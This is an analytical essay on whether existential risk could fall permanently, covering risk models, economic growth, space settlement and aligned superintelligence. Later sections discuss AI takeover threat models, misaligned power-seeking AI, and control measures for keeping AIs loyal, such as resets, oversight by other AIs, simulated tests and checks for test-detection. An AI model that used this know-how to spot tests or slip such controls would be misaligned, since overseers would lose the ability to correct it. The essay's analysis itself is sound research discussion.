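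In his example, the second peril arrives after 500 calm years and lasts for a century. This second peril makes a short-lived action about 18 or 19% less valuable, because humanity has to survive another dangerous century before it can enjoy most of the future. But an action that works for 2,000 years is about 22% more valuable with two perils than with one, presumably because it still protects humanity when the danger returns.

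One more peril would therefore be a modest setback, but a long series would be serious. Ten more centuries at 20% risk would leave humanity with about 11% of its previous chance of reaching the future beyond them. If such perils recurred at regular intervals forever, the Simple Model would still apply, but with a lower average risk.

The post-peril risk in Thorstad's model has to include the chance that the peril returns. Suppose the risk of catastrophe fell to one in a million per century, but each century also carried a 0.1% chance of returning permanently to a 20% risk. The safe period would last about a thousand centuries on average, and the future after the peril would be worth about 1,000v instead of 1,000,000v.

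### A floor, or a continuing fall?

In both models the post-peril risk stops falling at some level above zero. Muñoz Morán proved that if value grows polynomially or levels off, this keeps both the value of the future and the value of reducing risk finite. Each extra year multiplies the chance of survival by a number below one, so that chance eventually shrinks faster than value grows. His proof does not cover unlimited exponential growth, or risk that declines exponentially to zero.

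His path of slowly declining risk also has a floor. With constant value, the action is only about 5% more valuable on this path than under constant risk. He cautions that results for this path depend on how fast risk falls and how many years the calculation includes.

Even a low floor on annual risk has a large effect over long periods. At 0.01% per year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A civilisation facing that risk lasts about 10,000 years on average, so adding more distant years to the calculation hardly changes the result.

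Whether risk keeps falling after the peril matters far more than its level just after the peril. Suppose that risk drops to 1% per century after a two-century peril and then halves every century. The later risks add up to only about 2%, so humanity would have a 98% chance of never suffering a catastrophe once it had survived the peril. If something else ended the future after a billion years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 157,000v. If the risk instead stayed at 1% after the peril, the same cut would be worth 1.6v.

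## Could anything other than AI end the perils?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three causes other than AI that could make risk fall soon and stay low: people might become wiser, become richer, or settle other planets. For the pessimist, these changes would have to cut the risk two-hundredfold, from 20% per century to 0.1%, preferably within a few centuries.

### Wisdom

If, as Sagan thought, the danger comes from power outgrowing wisdom, it should recede once wisdom catches up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices fade, insights accumulate, and people get used to thinking about global risks and abstract probabilities.

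Thorstad does not deny that this could happen, but he objects that these are moderate, familiar trends, and that people who took extinction somewhat more seriously would not cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. He also notes how carefully Bostrom hedged. Even the optimist Bostrom describes does not claim that greater sanity alone would end the peril.

Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single agent that is very young and could acquire "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience and compassion as it matures. Groups can have traits that their members lack. A country with an independent central bank, for instance, may resist inflation more steadily than its voters would. So humanity might become much more patient even if individual people did not.

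Thorstad replies that Ord says little about why humanity should acquire these virtues or how they would lower risk so far and so fast. He then tests two of them, starting with unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the harm a global catastrophe would do. If its country has 5% of the world's people, a single world government would count twenty times as much harm. Thorstad says many countries are at least this large, and concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to policymakers.

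His population figures are slightly wrong, since only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The factor is about 6 for each of them, 24 for the United States and over a thousand for New Zealand. Small countries control few of the world's resources, though, so twenty is a fair rough figure. Even if risk fell in proportion, from 20% to 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only 1.6v if the peril lasted two centuries.

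This calculation covers only how much governments care about safety, but unity would also remove some of their reasons for creating danger. Countries build nuclear weapons largely because they fear one another, and a united world would have no rivals. For dangers that come from rivalry, the effect could be much larger than twentyfold. It would be smaller for dangers that come from a few people making a plague in secret. A world government could also turn into a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody has explained how countries would unite so deeply within a century or two.

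The other virtue is patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can represent people not yet born. Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, for example by making governments take climate change more seriously. But he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are, let alone one that demanded great sacrifices for people living millions of years from now.

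Perhaps safety does not require that much patience. At a risk of 20% per century, someone with 40 years left to live has about an 8.5% chance of dying in the catastrophe, so even voters who cared only about themselves would have good reason to pay for protection. But they would stop paying once reducing the risk further cost more than it was worth to them, which might happen long before the risk fell to 0.1% per century. How far they would go depends partly on how much they could afford.

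### Growth

When a poor country industrialises, pollution usually gets worse. Once its people are rich, they may care more about clean air than about buying more things, and pollution may fall. Economists call this rise and fall the *environmental Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk follows the same pattern.

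In his model, some people produce consumption goods and others produce safety. The risk at time t is

δ_t = δ·C_t^ε·H_t^(−β)

Here C_t is consumption, H_t is safety, and the constant δ on the right sets the overall scale. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises risk and how strongly safety lowers it. If both exponents equal 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the risk unchanged, while doubling consumption and quadrupling safety halves it. For risk to keep falling in this case, safety has to grow faster than consumption.

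A society might choose this as it grows richer because extra consumption becomes less important and staying alive becomes more important. Economists often represent the benefit of consumption with the formula (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where a higher γ means that the benefit of extra consumption falls faster. Suppose γ is 1.5, a typical estimate, and consumption is measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. Going from 200 to 400 then brings a tenth of the benefit of going from 2 to 4, but being alive is worth about three times as much at 200 as at 2.

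Aschenbrenner wrote in the abstract of his draft that people in the time of perils have the technology to destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. On this account, people put nearly all their effort into consumption while they are poor, and the risk rises. As they become rich, they move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that under a range of conditions the best policy makes this shift fast enough to drive the risk towards zero, leaving humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

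He concluded that faster growth raises risk at first but makes humanity safer overall, because people sooner become rich enough to want safety. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces part of his essay making this case to general readers. His draft allows that catastrophe may still be unavoidable in the end if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

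Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he raises several objections. Most of the risk that worries pessimists comes from AI and engineered diseases, and depends on what people know how to make rather than how much they consume. Consumption is a plausible cause of climate risk, since people burn fuel to produce what they consume. Thorstad also warns against simply replacing consumption with technology in the formula. Technology helps produce both consumption and safety in Aschenbrenner's model, so his proofs might no longer work after that change.

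Safety technology can also be dangerous. No number of extra workers could stop a large asteroid with today's technology, so full protection would require a way to deflect it. But someone could use the same technology to push an asteroid towards Earth. Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea for that reason.

Aschenbrenner's result holds if society divides its resources optimally, and Thorstad doubts that real societies will. Every country benefits when the world becomes safer, so each would like the others to pay. Politicians also have to win the next election, and the people who would gain most from lasting safety cannot vote because they do not exist yet.

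### A revised growth model

Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology itself drive the danger. The level of technology, A_t, determines the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x_t of this and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The risk is

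δ_t = δ̄·A_t^α·x_t^β

where δ̄ is again a constant. If people do not change their policy, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. This meets Thorstad's objection about consumption, and risk still rises and then falls under the best policy.

The risk falls far enough only under two conditions. First, β must be larger than α, which means that risk would fall if people kept their consumption steady and put all the gains from new technology into safety. With α at 1 and β at 2, for example, doubling the level of technology in this way halves the risk. Second, γ must be larger than 1. If γ equals 1, risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and if it is lower, risk never falls below a certain floor.

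Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated one case with technology growing at 2% a year. In that case, the risk of a catastrophe of humanity's own making is about 0.1% per year today, rises until around 2049, and then declines. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never suffering one. Their formulas imply a risk of about 13% over the next hundred years, 9% over the second hundred, and 6% over the third. The risk doesn't fall below 1% per century until the eighth.

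This decline is slow, but it never stops, so it would be enough to support the astronomical value thesis. Cutting the next century's risk by a tenth would raise humanity's chance of lasting survival by about one percentage point. These conclusions depend on whether the real world resembles the model.

The revised model partly answers the worry about dangerous safety technology, because people can also make themselves safer by leaving a technology unused, which requires no risky research. Restraint does not prevent natural dangers such as asteroids, but these are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century.

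A harder problem is that they assume β is larger than α. Otherwise, no matter how rich people become, a catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. For engineered diseases, the assumption requires that a richer society can always buy enough detection, vaccines and restrictions to more than offset each new way of making a pathogen. That may be true, but the model gives no reason to believe it.

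The objection about real policy remains, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner openly assume the best policy. Their ideal planner does not have to be especially altruistic, since the planner discounts the future at 2% a year and so cares little about people living thousands of years from now. But they note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that governments do far too little about existential risk even by this standard.

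The evidence on spending is mixed. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures people take mainly for other reasons. They add that three centuries ago hardly anyone had the idea of a man-made existential catastrophe, so the effort must have grown from almost nothing. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), models in which societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer seem to fit the data. But for the growth argument to work, spending also has to rise fast enough and go to the right dangers.

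Rivalry between countries is a particular problem. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, a commenter pointed out that fear of conquest may lead countries to pay for war and dangerous technology, however much they consume. A rich country can fear its neighbours as much as a poor one does, and it has more to spend on weapons.

In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also covered dangers that come from developing a technology, such as building an AI with unknown effects. Risk can still rise and then fall in this case, but β must exceed α by enough to offset the extra danger of developing technology quickly. Speeding up development may then raise or lower the total risk. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they claim only that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily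 be high.

Growth may simply come too late to deal with AI. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world is 2038. At 2% growth a year, people will be only about a quarter richer by then than they are in 2026, and in the simulation they do not start giving up consumption for safety until about 2049. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this all-or-nothing start is unappealing, and say that a small change to the model would remove it.)

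The growth argument also assumes that humans are still in charge, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes. If powerful AI systems took over with fixed values and had not yet recognised the danger that consumption creates, they might never take the measures needed to reduce it.

### Settling other planets

A species that lives on one planet can die in a single disaster. If people lived on three planets, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 0.1%. Sagan concluded that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", and Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only realistic hope of surviving in the long run.

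The calculation works well for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets at around the same time. But Ord puts natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. Even if settling Mars also eliminated the risks from climate change and nuclear war, his estimate of total risk would fall only from about 16.7% to 16.5%.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that settling other planets would offer little protection against the dangers that make up most of the total risk. He finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could control all life on Earth but fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. People who killed everyone on Earth with an engineered disease could probably get it to Mars too.

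He may be too quick to dismiss the protection a Mars settlement could offer against disease. The journey takes around seven months, long enough for symptoms of many infections to appear on the way, so a settlement might survive an accidental release or an attack by people who had not planned for the settlement. But it would have to manage without supplies from Earth, and nobody knows how soon that will be possible. Even if settling Mars removed the whole pandemic risk, the larger danger from unaligned AI would remain.

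Ćirković has a better reply for the distant future. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread across many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began in one part of it. Suppose hostile machines set out from a star 100 light years away at half the speed of light. News of them would arrive after 100 years and the machines after 200, leaving a century to prepare. If the machines travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about one year.

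Thorstad replies that people will not have spread that far for many millennia. Ships travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star and 10,000 years to go 100 light years. At a 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years is about 2 in 10 billion. Even if Ćirković is right about how a civilisation stays safe once it has spread between the stars, that does not explain how humanity would survive long enough to spread. Machines might settle the stars much faster, but this route to safety would then involve AI.

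Some writers think expansion would make humanity less safe. Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres, who warn that space settlements could lead to new military conflicts.

### What the three routes leave open

Wisdom, wealth and distance might work better together than alone. A richer, more united humanity could pay for much better defences against disease, and settlements on other planets could provide a backup. Suppose all this eliminated every danger except unaligned AI, which continued to pose Ord's 10% risk in every century. The future would be worth 9v in the Simple Model, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, would still be worth only 0.1v.

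People could avoid this danger by never building superintelligence. A worldwide ban would require the unity and patience that Ord hopes for, and it would have to last as long as anyone could build superintelligence. If a ban had a 99% chance of holding through each century, it would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. A ban might still be useful for gaining time, but lasting safety would require either near-perfect enforcement or AI that is safe to build.

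The three routes also give no reason to expect new technologies to stop creating new dangers. A reader of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper suggested that this could happen if humanity reaches *technological maturity*, which Bostrom defines as having close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A civilisation at that stage could build defences against every known threat without worrying that some later invention would defeat them. But reaching it might take a very long time at the pace of human research, and the danger would continue until then. Superintelligent researchers might get there much sooner.

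Another reader complained that Thorstad had neglected AI, the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. His footnote on AI does outline the argument that it might end the perils by placing civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every existential risk.

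## How would aligned superintelligence end the perils?

The single entity in Thorstad's footnote is what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. It could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one would solve coordination problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers. For example, two rival countries might both be safer if neither worked on engineered diseases, but each may start a programme because it can't be sure that the other hasn't. A singleton has no rival, so it wouldn't have this reason to start one.

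In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from natural disasters and would make fewer mistakes with dangerous technology than humans do. If it also formed a singleton, he argues, wars and arms races would end.

The singleton might not have to be very clever. *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes his test of how capable a singleton would have to be to eventually settle much of the reachable universe, if it were patient and careful about existential risk. Human intelligence appears to be enough. On this view, humanity is in danger mainly because it is divided and impatient. Ord agrees, but Thorstad objected that Ord gives little reason to expect people to change. Bostrom's route avoids this objection because engineers could build an AI that is patient and undivided from the start, if they knew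 how to align it.

Building superintelligence would be dangerous, though. According to the *Superintelligence 27* notes, Bostrom thought the *state risks* of waiting without advanced AI were low compared with the *step risk* of creating it. This is a large part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, even though he thought superintelligence could make humanity safe.

### How the danger would fall

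The developments Carl Shulman lists in the EA Forum entry do not require a singleton. His list addresses the dangers one at a time, and he defended parts of it in replies to other readers.

The most important danger is misaligned AI. One reader asked why aligned AI could stop misaligned AI at least 99.9% of the time, and suggested that this danger alone might leave a risk of 1 to 5% per century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI is so threatening today because it would have room to grow. Most of the energy and raw material in the Solar System is unused, and he thinks these resources could support trillions of AIs for every human alive. If aligned AIs multiplied first and used those resources, a rogue AI that appeared later would have little left to grow on. It would also be vastly outnumbered by equally capable AIs, many of them working as police.

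This is a good reason to think that AI would become less dangerous after the transition, even if people still made occasional mistakes. But it holds only if the AIs already in place are aligned. If they all shared a hidden fault, having more of them would make things worse.

Barriers and sterilisation, two of the defences against disease on Shulman's list, can stop pathogens nobody has seen before, so defenders would not have to predict each new one.

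Weapons of mass destruction are partly a problem of crime and partly one of war. States already have fairly strong monopolies on force within their borders. Shulman argues that there would be more than enough AI police to stop terrorists from using such weapons if all military equipment, and the robots and AI systems that support it, could be trusted not to join a coup or break a treaty. For war between states, he proposes treaties enforced by AI systems that all the parties help build and inspect.

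Other items on his list would limit the damage from disasters that happen anyway. Advanced technology could protect neutral countries from nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that may follow a nuclear war. If supply chains were short enough for people to make most goods locally, a region that lost its trading partners could still rebuild. These measures could keep a war from becoming an existential catastrophe.

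AI could also make space settlement happen soon enough to matter. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. At that speed, a journey of 100 light years takes about one century, compared with a hundred centuries at 1% of the speed of light. With a 20% risk per century, the faster journey raises humanity's chance of surviving until the craft arrive from about 2 in 10 billion to about 80%.

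But attackers could travel just as fast, so distant settlements would get very little warning. Their safety would depend mostly on whether a star system is easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks defense might be easier.

### How low could the risk go?

When a reader asked Shulman what the risk would be once civilisation had reached such a stable state, he said about one in a million per century, roughly the rate at which he would expect an encounter with an alien civilisation. He set aside divine intervention and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that someone could switch off. He thought the simulation possibility was a good reason not to claim that the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present.

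A risk of one in a million is a hundred times lower than the lowest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. In the example from his model where the perils last two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 16,000v. That is a thousand times as much as when the post-peril risk is 0.1%, but only about a sixtieth of the value of a million centuries like this one. Later centuries would have to be more valuable to close the gap, which is easy to imagine if civilisation fills the Solar System.

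Shulman gave the figure in a short reply, without a calculation. It is best read as an expectation of near-complete protection, since it allows for almost no risk from crime, war or accident.

### The expected lifetime of civilisation

Shulman thinks humanity has a more than 50% chance of reaching this state. Rethink Priorities quotes him as concluding that, with those odds, civilisation's life expectancy would be "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%".

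On a logarithmic scale, going from a thousand years to a million is as large a step as going from a million to a billion, because each multiplies the time by a thousand. Suppose civilisation either reaches Shulman's state soon and then lasts 100 million years on average, or keeps facing a 20% risk per century and lasts about 500 years. Its expected lifetime depends on the chance of reaching that state as follows.

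| Chance of reaching the stable state | Expected lifetime in years | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 8.0 |
| 50% | 50 million | 7.7 |
| 10% | 10 million | 7.0 |
| 1% | 1 million | 6.0 |
| 0% | 500 | 2.7 |

The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* used a continuing risk of extinction as a reason to give the distant future less weight. Shulman objected that this reasoning requires more than 99% confidence that civilisation will never reach a stable state. Halving the chance of reaching one halves the expected lifetime, which hardly matters when the lifetimes being compared differ by a factor of 200,000. Someone would have to be almost certain that no such state is coming to bring the average down to thousands of years.

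He cited a result from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when we are unsure which discount rate is correct, the lowest plausible rate determines how much weight the distant future gets. Similarly, the lowest plausible risk determines our chance of long-term survival. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% per century forever or one in a million, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 50%. Averaging the two risks first, to get 10% per century, would wrongly give 0.5%. Economists have argued about whether Weitzman's method is right for money, but the survival calculation follows from the rules of probability.

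The argument shows that civilisation can have a long expected lifetime without a guarantee of safety. It does not by itself show that reducing risk this century is worth a lot, because that requires the same world to be dangerous now and safe later. If this century's danger is equally high whether or not safety comes later, and there is a 50% chance of reaching Shulman's state after the two perilous centuries, then cutting risk from 20% to 18%, as in the worked case, is worth about 8,000v.

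One general reason to expect stability, according to Shulman, is that the world will keep "bouncing around" until it falls into a stable situation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that if society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

But extinction is also a stable state. If each century carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of reaching lasting safety, civilisation has only a one in five chance of reaching safety first. It will eventually reach one or the other, and the odds depend on how likely each is per century. Shulman's confidence therefore has to come mainly from the specific protections on his list.

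### Keeping the danger low

Rethink Priorities points out that aligned AI would have to solve existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. Until recently, advocates had said little about how this would work. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he admitted that his account of societies lasting billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no detailed technical report supported it.

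*AGI and Lock-in* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

Such an institution first needs a lasting record of its goal. Written constitutions are poor records because they don't cover situations their writers did not foresee. An institution could instead store minds that understand the goal, either AIs trained for the purpose or detailed copies of human brains, and run them whenever the goal needed interpreting. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

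These minds would be digital, so computers could copy them exactly and repair damage. Suppose three copies of a file each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point. A computer that goes with the majority will be wrong about three times in a million, and with five copies only about once in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, and a single meteor could destroy every copy stored on the same computer. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

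A perfect record does not guarantee perfect behaviour. An AI that works in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several ways to prevent this drift:

- The institution could often reset AIs to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- AIs that had learned a great deal could work under the supervision of AIs that had learned less, and so had had less opportunity to change.
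- For an important decision, it could wake many copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed.
- If some argument kept producing disagreement, it could stop its AIs from considering that argument at all.

The institution could also test its AIs in simulated emergencies, and look inside them for signs of disloyalty. Testers as capable as the AI they were testing should be able to spot any clue that would reveal the test to it. This becomes harder if the institution wants to build AIs more capable than its testers. The paper suggests taking small steps, with many testers checking each new AI.

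No government has lasted anything like a million years, but proponents think the usual causes of collapse could disappear. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Aligned AIs would not turn against the regime, as soldiers and police sometimes do. Human leaders die, and their successors may want something different, whereas an AI does not age and can be copied as many times as the institution needs.

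Ageing may matter less than this suggests. The paper includes an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. So a ruler who lived forever would not be enough to make a government stable. Loyal AIs in the army and police would probably make more difference.

New technology has disrupted governments too, and it is what worries pessimists most. MacAskill argues that this source of disruption would fade as civilisation approached technological maturity and Bostrom's urn of inventions emptied. If superintelligent researchers made the remaining inventions quickly, civilisation might face many dangers at once, but not an endless supply of them.

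Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. The paper assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, and calculates whether it could afford to have an AI watch every person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the cost below $900 a year.

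They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival military power, or leaving for places in space it did not control.

Most of these arguments are about whether the institution would survive, not whether people would. One is that pandemics would not threaten an AI civilisation because AIs have no bodies to infect. Another is that it could live through a volcanic winter on nuclear power. Neither would help humans who were sick or starving. The institution would keep existential risk low only if its goals included protecting people and it had the means to do so.

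### Three forms of the AI route

Advocates describe at least three kinds of world in which AI keeps the peace.

In the first, a single AI system dominates. MacAskill describes how a country, company or alliance that had become the world's only great power could set this up. That power would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it control over the military and police robots, store copies in many places, and use the original version to check later ones for drift. Under Riedel's 2021 definition of lock-in, which *What is lock in* reports, an AGI singleton's values are locked in if they are stable.

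This form requires less intelligence than people often assume. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human ability, because an institution that is already dominant can compensate for less capable AI by using more of it. Becoming dominant is the difficult part. Either most of the world's powers would have to agree to create the institution, or one of them would have to get far ahead of the rest. Whether getting that far ahead would take an intelligence explosion is a separate question.

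In the second form, several powers keep their own AI systems but bind them with treaties. Countries find it hard to make lasting promises because a future government may break them. If two countries could jointly design AIs with the goal of upholding a compromise, and gave them enough force to do it, each could rely on the other. MacAskill adds that each country would have to verify that all the military and police AIs in both countries obeyed the treaty.

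Ending the perils by treaty would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems. Each government would also have to control nearly all the force in its own territory, and the treaty would have to cover everyone capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Such a treaty comes close to being a singleton for the subjects it covers, even if the countries remain independent in other ways.

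MacAskill also considers a world that stays stable without treaties because defence is much easier than attack, so each power could keep what it has. This would discourage conquest, but it would not stop someone from releasing a disease unless the defences also worked against diseases.

In the third form, humans stay in charge and use AI to strengthen their institutions. AI systems could speed up vaccine research, watch for new pathogens, inspect weapons sites and help officials foresee dangers. Ord's route to existential security is close to this, though he relies on norms and treaties rather than AI. Power could remain widely shared, and the AI would not have to preserve a fixed goal for millions of years.

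The drawback is that people could also vote to dismantle the protections. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise where an institution resists all changes except those made through a few processes its founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

| Form | AI capability needed | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | About human level, in very large numbers, with goals that stay fixed | Nearly complete |
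| Several systems bound by treaties | Similar, and each side must be able to verify the other's systems | Shared among a few powers, each dominant at home |
| Human institutions strengthened by AI | Enough to provide strong defences and reliable enforcement | Can be wide, but enforcement must reach every serious threat |

An institution could become permanent gradually, by using each period of stability to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. He imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40.

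This idea is stronger than it looks. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and each stage has a 5% chance of failing. The government would have about a 36% chance of completing twenty stages, which would cover more than ten million years. If every stage lasted 10 years, twenty stages would cover only 200 years. The difference depends on the government continuing to get better at staying in power, which the example assumes.

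### Limits that the proponents accept

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly discusses what is possible, with little on how likely it is. It expresses confidence that an institution could preserve information and, once dominant, resist its enemies, but less confidence that anyone can align AGI and keep it aligned. It finds no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't rule out every possible source of drift.

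Their confidence also depends on how long the institution has to last. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. It could ban new technology, and even new philosophy, to avoid any situation its founders had not considered. Such a civilisation would be very safe, but it would give up most of the growth that made later centuries so valuable in the models, so its centuries might be worth little more than this one.

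To stay stable for longer periods, a society would have to leave Earth, and it might meet aliens as powerful as itself. If aliens don't interfere, the authors think a society that is stable for a trillion years is probably possible. They would put the probability that it is feasible at 20% or more. They also worry that a cyberattack could do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

They concede that repeatedly resetting and testing AIs might be cruel if AIs can suffer. They also concede that an institution nobody can overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe if it had bad values, so the methods that could make humanity permanently safe could also make a tyranny permanent.

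MacAskill's 2025 essay restates the case for stability and adds more on defence, immortality and people who redesign their own minds. But he draws a different conclusion from it than Shulman does, arguing that this century could settle *how good* the future is. He also thinks a global dictator would be more likely than the average person to be sadistic or narcissistic. He is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as expected variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than the risk of extinction or AI takeover. The essay gives no new figure for the risk that would remain afterwards.

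More recent work by MacAskill is about the institutions themselves. His Forethought page lists several pieces from January 2026, including *AGI and World Government*, written with Rose Hadshar, and *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*.

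## What could keep risk high even with aligned AI?

*Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that someone may need to conclude that aligned AI will bring humanity lasting safety, and that reducing existential risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable.

| Group | Premises | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| High risk now | 1–6 | People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, will have strong incentives to deploy them, and will find aligned ones much harder to build. Some misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are serious but will not kill everyone first. |
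| Lasting safety | 7–11 | Aligned AI can deal with the other dangers, stops misaligned AI and stays aligned. Bad actors never control it, and no unknown danger destroys humanity. |
| A big, good future | 12–16 | Aligned AI creates a great deal of value. The lives of humans, animals and digital minds go well enough, and humanity meets no aliens. |
| Moral framework | 17–18 | Value adds up across lives, and future lives do not count for much less than present ones. |

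Bernard took the first five premises from Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power. They explain why risk is high now, so if they are false because alignment turns out to be easy, humanity is safer than pessimists think. The premises about a good future and about morality mostly affect how much survival is worth. Whether risk would stay low once people had aligned AI depends mainly on the five premises about lasting safety.

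### Multiplying the premises

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.5¹⁸, or about 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. It would reach 10% only if each premise had about an 88% chance of being true.

Bernard says readers should put little weight on these numbers. Some of the premises may be unnecessary. For example, only the strongest versions of the argument need digital minds, and alignment that lasted a million centuries would do almost as well as alignment that lasted forever. He also admits that the calculation may commit the *multiple stage fallacy*. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough steps and multiplies the probabilities, because people tend to forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened, and that other routes may lead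 to the same result.

The premises are also correlated. For instance, an AI that could solve the other existential risks would be more likely to stop misaligned AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI turns out to be both powerful and easy to control, and that each premise has a 95% chance of being true if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 75% chance overall, but the chance that all 18 are true rises from 0.56% to about 24%. The real effect would be smaller, because some premises, such as the claim that future lives matter, don't depend on how AI develops.

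Rethink Priorities concludes that a low probability is reasonable, and that anyone relying on this case alone would have to be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%. The report gives little support for that figure, because it assigns no probability to any premise. The narrower question of whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety also involves multiplying far fewer probabilities. Five independent premises give about 3% if each is 50% likely and 59% if each is 90% likely, so the answer depends on how strong the case for each premise is.

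### Dangers that AI might not remove

Bernard doubts that even very capable AI could deal with every risk. It might predict supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and solar flares, or soften their effects, but not be able to prevent them. Wars between great powers may be even harder to deal with, and AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to protect people.

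Proponents have a good reply on natural dangers, since AI doesn't have to prevent an eruption if it can help enough people survive to rebuild. On Ord's estimate of natural risk, the post-peril risk could fall to 0.01% per century even if AI did nothing about these dangers. Reaching Shulman's figure of one in a million would require some protection against them too.

Engineered diseases are more difficult. Unless defences keep up with new pathogens, someone has to stop people from making and releasing them. Bernard thinks existing evidence cannot show whether technology will favour attack or defence, and that stopping everyone may require more monitoring than people will accept. Shulman's barriers and sterilisation are meant to give defence the advantage, but nobody has shown that they would be cheap and reliable enough to protect everyone.

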